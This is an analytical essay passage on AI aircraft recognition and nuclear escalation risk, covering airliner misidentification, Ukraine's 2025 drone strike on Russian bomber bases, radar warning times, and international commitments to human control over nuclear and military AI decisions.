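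For an airliner to cause a nuclear exchange, a crew would have to label it a bomber, the crew's superiors would have to believe that an attack had begun, and a leader would have to conclude that the attack was nuclear and retaliate before anyone had taken a closer look. The leader's decision is the least likely of these steps. Missile warnings put pressure on leaders because they may lose their own missiles if they wait. A bomber still hours away has destroyed nothing, and a fighter can inspect it.

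The decision rule used earlier for retaliation shows how much this matters. With a harm of 9 from retaliating wrongly and a harm of 1 from waiting, the leader needed to be more than 90% sure. If waiting does only a tenth as much harm, because the missiles and submarines are safe for now, the threshold becomes

9 / (9 + 0.1) ≈ 99%

A lone aircraft is also weak evidence of a nuclear attack, for the same reason that five missiles seemed too few to Petrov. One passage in Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine refers to reliable information about a massed launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. One mislabelled airliner would not fit that description.

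If many airliners were mislabelled as bombers at the same moment, they might look like a formation. A faulty software update or a new kind of jamming could cause this. The remedy would be to check a source that does not depend on the faulty software, which worked in 1979. Flight plans, radio calls and reports from fighter pilots could all serve.

The picture is less reassuring where nuclear-armed states are neighbours. An aircraft flying at 900 km/h would cover the roughly 400 km between Lahore and Delhi in about 27 minutes, and both India and Pakistan have fighters that can carry nuclear weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that short distances between nuclear-armed neighbours increase the pressure to respond, although the fear of fallout on their own territory may restrain them.

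Some air-defence missiles can carry nuclear warheads. Russia has an estimated 200 warheads for such missiles and stores them apart from the launchers. If it sent them to its batteries during a war, a crew that mistook an airliner for a bomber could fire a nuclear missile at it. This is unlikely, but it means that misidentifying an aircraft could lead to nuclear use without a leader first misjudging an attack.

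More plausibly, an error would worsen an existing crisis. Twenty-five days before Petrov's alarm, Soviet forces had shot down Korean Air Lines 007. If Petrov had passed the warning on as genuine, it would have reached leaders in an angry confrontation with Washington. Better recognition of airliners could prevent such shootdowns, and this is the strongest argument that it could reduce nuclear risk.

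### The attack on Russia's bomber bases

Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 tested part of the counterforce argument. The Ukrainian security service, the SBU, had spent 18 months smuggling small drones and explosives into Russia. Lorries carried 117 drones in wooden containers with remote-controlled roofs towards five air bases. The attack on one base, Ukrainka, failed because the explosives went off on the way.

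The Security Service of Ukraine claims in *June 1, 2025* that the drones destroyed 41 aircraft. Analysts at the defence publisher Janes compared videos of the attack with satellite images taken before and after it, including radar images, and confirmed far fewer. The table combines the losses in Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) with the publisher's count of the bomber fleet before the attack.

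| Type | In service before | Destroyed | Damaged | Possibly damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-160 bomber | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tu-95MS bomber | 55 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Tu-22M3 bomber | 58 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| A-50 radar aircraft | Not given | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| An-12 transport | Not given | 1 | 0 | 0 |

American officials estimated that the attack destroyed about ten aircraft, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*. The confirmed losses were 13% of the Tu-95MS fleet and about 9% of all the bombers in the table.

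Accounts of the software are less reliable. Litnarovych's *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases. Here’s How* repeats a report from the news account Clash Report that developers had trained AI targeting on Soviet-era bombers in a museum at Poltava. This is plausible, since Ukraine inherited such aircraft from the Soviet Union. It would also be an unusually easy way around the shortage of signatures, because the developers could photograph real bombers from any angle without needing a GAN or a simulator. But in the statement quoted by Janes, the SBU said only that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue "along a preplanned route", and that the warhead went off on contact with the target.

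A drone can follow a route and explode on contact without recognising anything. Janes thinks operators probably took manual control near the targets. Even if the museum story is true, the software only had to find large aircraft standing in the open at known bomber bases, where hardly any airliners were likely to be parked. The operation therefore shows that a state can destroy nuclear-capable bombers with cheap conventional weapons, but it is poor evidence that automatic recognition made this possible.

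Russia responded with conventional weapons. On the night of 6 June, two Tu-160s and five Tu-95s fired 36 cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, according to Trench Art's *Why Russia's Giant Tu-160 Bombers Finally Joined the Air War on Ukraine*. Trench Art's *Why Didn't Ukraine Target Russia's Best Bombers* reports that in the following weeks the air force moved nearly all its surviving Tu-95s to Ukrainka, about 3,700 miles from the Ukrainian border. The distance made another drone attack harder, but crowding the aircraft together made them a better target for an opponent with long-range missiles.

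### Why no nuclear response followed

Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, gives several reasons. Russia's nuclear doctrine is aimed mainly at the United States. Russia was in practice using its bombers as conventional weapons, so Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to attack them. Bombers make up only 12–13% of Russia's nuclear delivery vehicles, so losing a few did not prevent it from retaliating against a nuclear attack. In terms of the decision rule, the losses barely increased the harm from waiting.

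This counts against the simplest version of the counterforce argument, in which any successful attack on nuclear forces brings nuclear use close. It is much weaker evidence about an attack by the United States, or one that also hit submarines and silos. Russia knew that Ukraine could not follow the drones with a nuclear strike. If American drones had destroyed the same bombers, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether this was the start of a disarming attack.

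One attack that didn't lead to nuclear escalation is weak evidence about how likely escalation was. Starchak also mentions damage to at least two Tu-95s at Engels in 2022 and a strike on a cruise-missile store there in March 2025. If these and the June attack were three independent trials, each with the same chance q of causing nuclear escalation, setting (1 − q)³ = 0.05 gives q ≈ 63%. Three attacks without escalation therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above 63%. Nobody believed the chance was that high, so Starchak's explanation deserves more weight than the number of attacks.

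Recognition would matter more if Russia dispersed its bombers in a crisis, but there might be fairly few sites to search. Starchak reports that only about a quarter of Russia's roughly 100 military airfields have the 3,000-metre runway that the Tu-95MS and Tu-160 need. That leaves about 25, plus any large civil airports Russia chose to use.

Russia could have protected its bombers with shelters, but it had built none for these aircraft by June 2025. A few days before the attack, officials showed the defence minister a model of a semi-open fabric hangar that would not have stopped the drones. Starchak blames inertia, the concern that hangars would reduce flexibility, and the old assumption that nobody would dare to attack nuclear bombers. Fetter and Sankaran may still be right that a determined owner can hide its forces, but Russia did very little to protect these bombers despite three years'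 warning.

Replacing the aircraft will take longer than moving them. Neither the Tu-95MS nor the Tu-22M3 is still in production, and Starchak says Russia builds one strategic bomber a year, so making up the losses would take at least seven years. A Russian military blogger quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia Faces Struggle to Replace Bombers Lost in Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025) said Russia produces four new Tu-160s a year. Russia could also compensate with more missiles, so the attack might influence the arms race even though it did not cause escalation.

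### How much time a bomber leaves

Faster recognition has little value if the decision can wait for hours, and a great deal if only minutes remain. How long a bomber leaves depends mostly on where a sensor first detects it. Because the Earth is curved, a radar near the ground can see an object at height h only within a distance of roughly

d = 4.12 √h

where d is in kilometres and h in metres. An aircraft at 10,000 metres comes over the horizon 412 km away, and a cruise missile at 100 metres only 41 km away. The table gives the time each would then need to reach the radar, with some earlier moments for comparison.

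| Moment of detection | Distance left | Speed | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-95 takes off from a distant base | 8,000 km | 710 km/h | 11 hours |
| Tu-160 takes off from a distant base | 8,000 km | 960 km/h | 8 hours |
| Over-the-horizon radar detects a Tu-95 | 3,000 km | 710 km/h | 4 hours |
| Tu-95 comes over the horizon at 10,000 m | 412 km | 710 km/h | 35 minutes |
| Tu-160 comes over the horizon at 10,000 m | 412 km | 960 km/h | 26 minutes |
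| Cruise missile comes over the horizon at 100 m | 41 km | 750 km/h | 3 minutes |

If satellites or distant radars have tracked a bomber since take-off, national leaders have far more time than the two to 14 minutes in Fetter and Sankaran's missile examples. Identifying the bomber five minutes sooner makes almost no difference to those leaders, but it could help an air-defence crew that has only half an hour.

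Cruise missiles complicate this because a bomber can release them 2,500 km from the target and turn for home without coming within range of the radar that is supposed to recognise it. The radar crew then has about three minutes to identify a small, low-flying object. The software would need to tell missiles from light aircraft and drones, and a library of bombers and airliners would be of little use for that.

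To prevent surprise, a defender would have to recognise the bomber much further out, while there was still time to respond. Over-the-horizon radars reach that far, but they cannot record an aircraft's shape. Satellites or patrolling radar aircraft might help.

Faster recognition could also make two rivals react to each other more quickly. If bomber crews started their engines on a false warning today, as they did in 1980, the other side's software might detect the preparations in satellite images within minutes. The detection would be correct, and the rival might then put its own forces on alert. When intelligence was slower, an alarm sometimes passed before the other side noticed it.

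Armed forces are nevertheless adopting AI for speed. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, called AI integral to its mission because it helps interpret large flows of data. Daryl Kimball quotes this in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and warns that the speed may weaken human oversight of both decisions and plans. With bombers, unlike missiles, leaders have hours to decide, so they would lose that oversight largely by choice.

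### What human control over launch leaves out

On 16 November 2024 the United States and China affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It also covers only the decision, not the information that reaches the person who decides. A president could comply with the statement and still order a nuclear strike because software had mislabelled a group of aircraft.

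France and Britain have made a broader promise to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Identifying an incoming aircraft could well be such an action. But an operator who passes on a label without checking it is still involved, and the earlier evidence on automation bias gives some reason to expect operators to do this.

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025) quotes both commitments. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI, and lists automation bias and misleading outputs among its concerns. The demand would probably cover a classifier inside a nuclear warning system, but might not cover one in an ordinary air-defence battery, even if its reports eventually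 reached the national leadership.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained (RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, 2026), and Assembly resolutions do not bind states. The United States voted against this resolution and a broader one on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. It argued that the broader resolution might lead to centralised global control of the technology (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

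In October 2026 the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, launched a forum on military AI, part of a centre that all five major nuclear powers help to fund. The institute's head, Robin Geiss, said AI was spreading into early warning and reconnaissance and that it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control" (ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026)). Separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement to keep talking but no firm commitment to restrict the weapons (Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

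Donald Trump and Xi Jinping returned to the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers more than nuclear weapons, but firing one missile at one aircraft would hardly count as a major operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

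A September agreement, in which the two countries decided to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, may be more useful in an actual incident (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). If a classifier mistook airliners for bombers, officers could use the half hour before the aircraft arrived to ask the other side, whose answer might be a lie but would not depend on the faulty software.

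### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It counted each bomber as one warhead, although a Tu-160 can carry 12 nuclear cruise missiles, so it limited bomber weapons only loosely. Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the limits while the two sides worked on a new agreement, and no negotiations had begun by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Russia has said it will stay within the old limits for now.

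Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen to discuss reducing nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Kimball wants the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France to freeze the number of their long-range missiles and bombers while they negotiate.

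New START permitted hangars for bombers only if they did not interfere with counting the aircraft. Now that the treaty has ended, Russia can build closed shelters without breaking any agreement. These would make its bombers harder to attack and might ease its fear of a surprise strike, but its rivals would be less sure how many bombers it had and whether they were still at their bases.

The treaty also let each side lawfully study the other's aircraft, through inspections at air bases and exhibitions at which the owner of a new type had to demonstrate its distinguishing features. Inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so most of this access had ended before the treaty expired. Russia's next bomber, the PAK DA, was due to begin state test flights in 2026. Unless a new agreement restores the exhibitions, American developers will have to build the bomber's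 signature from intelligence and simulation.
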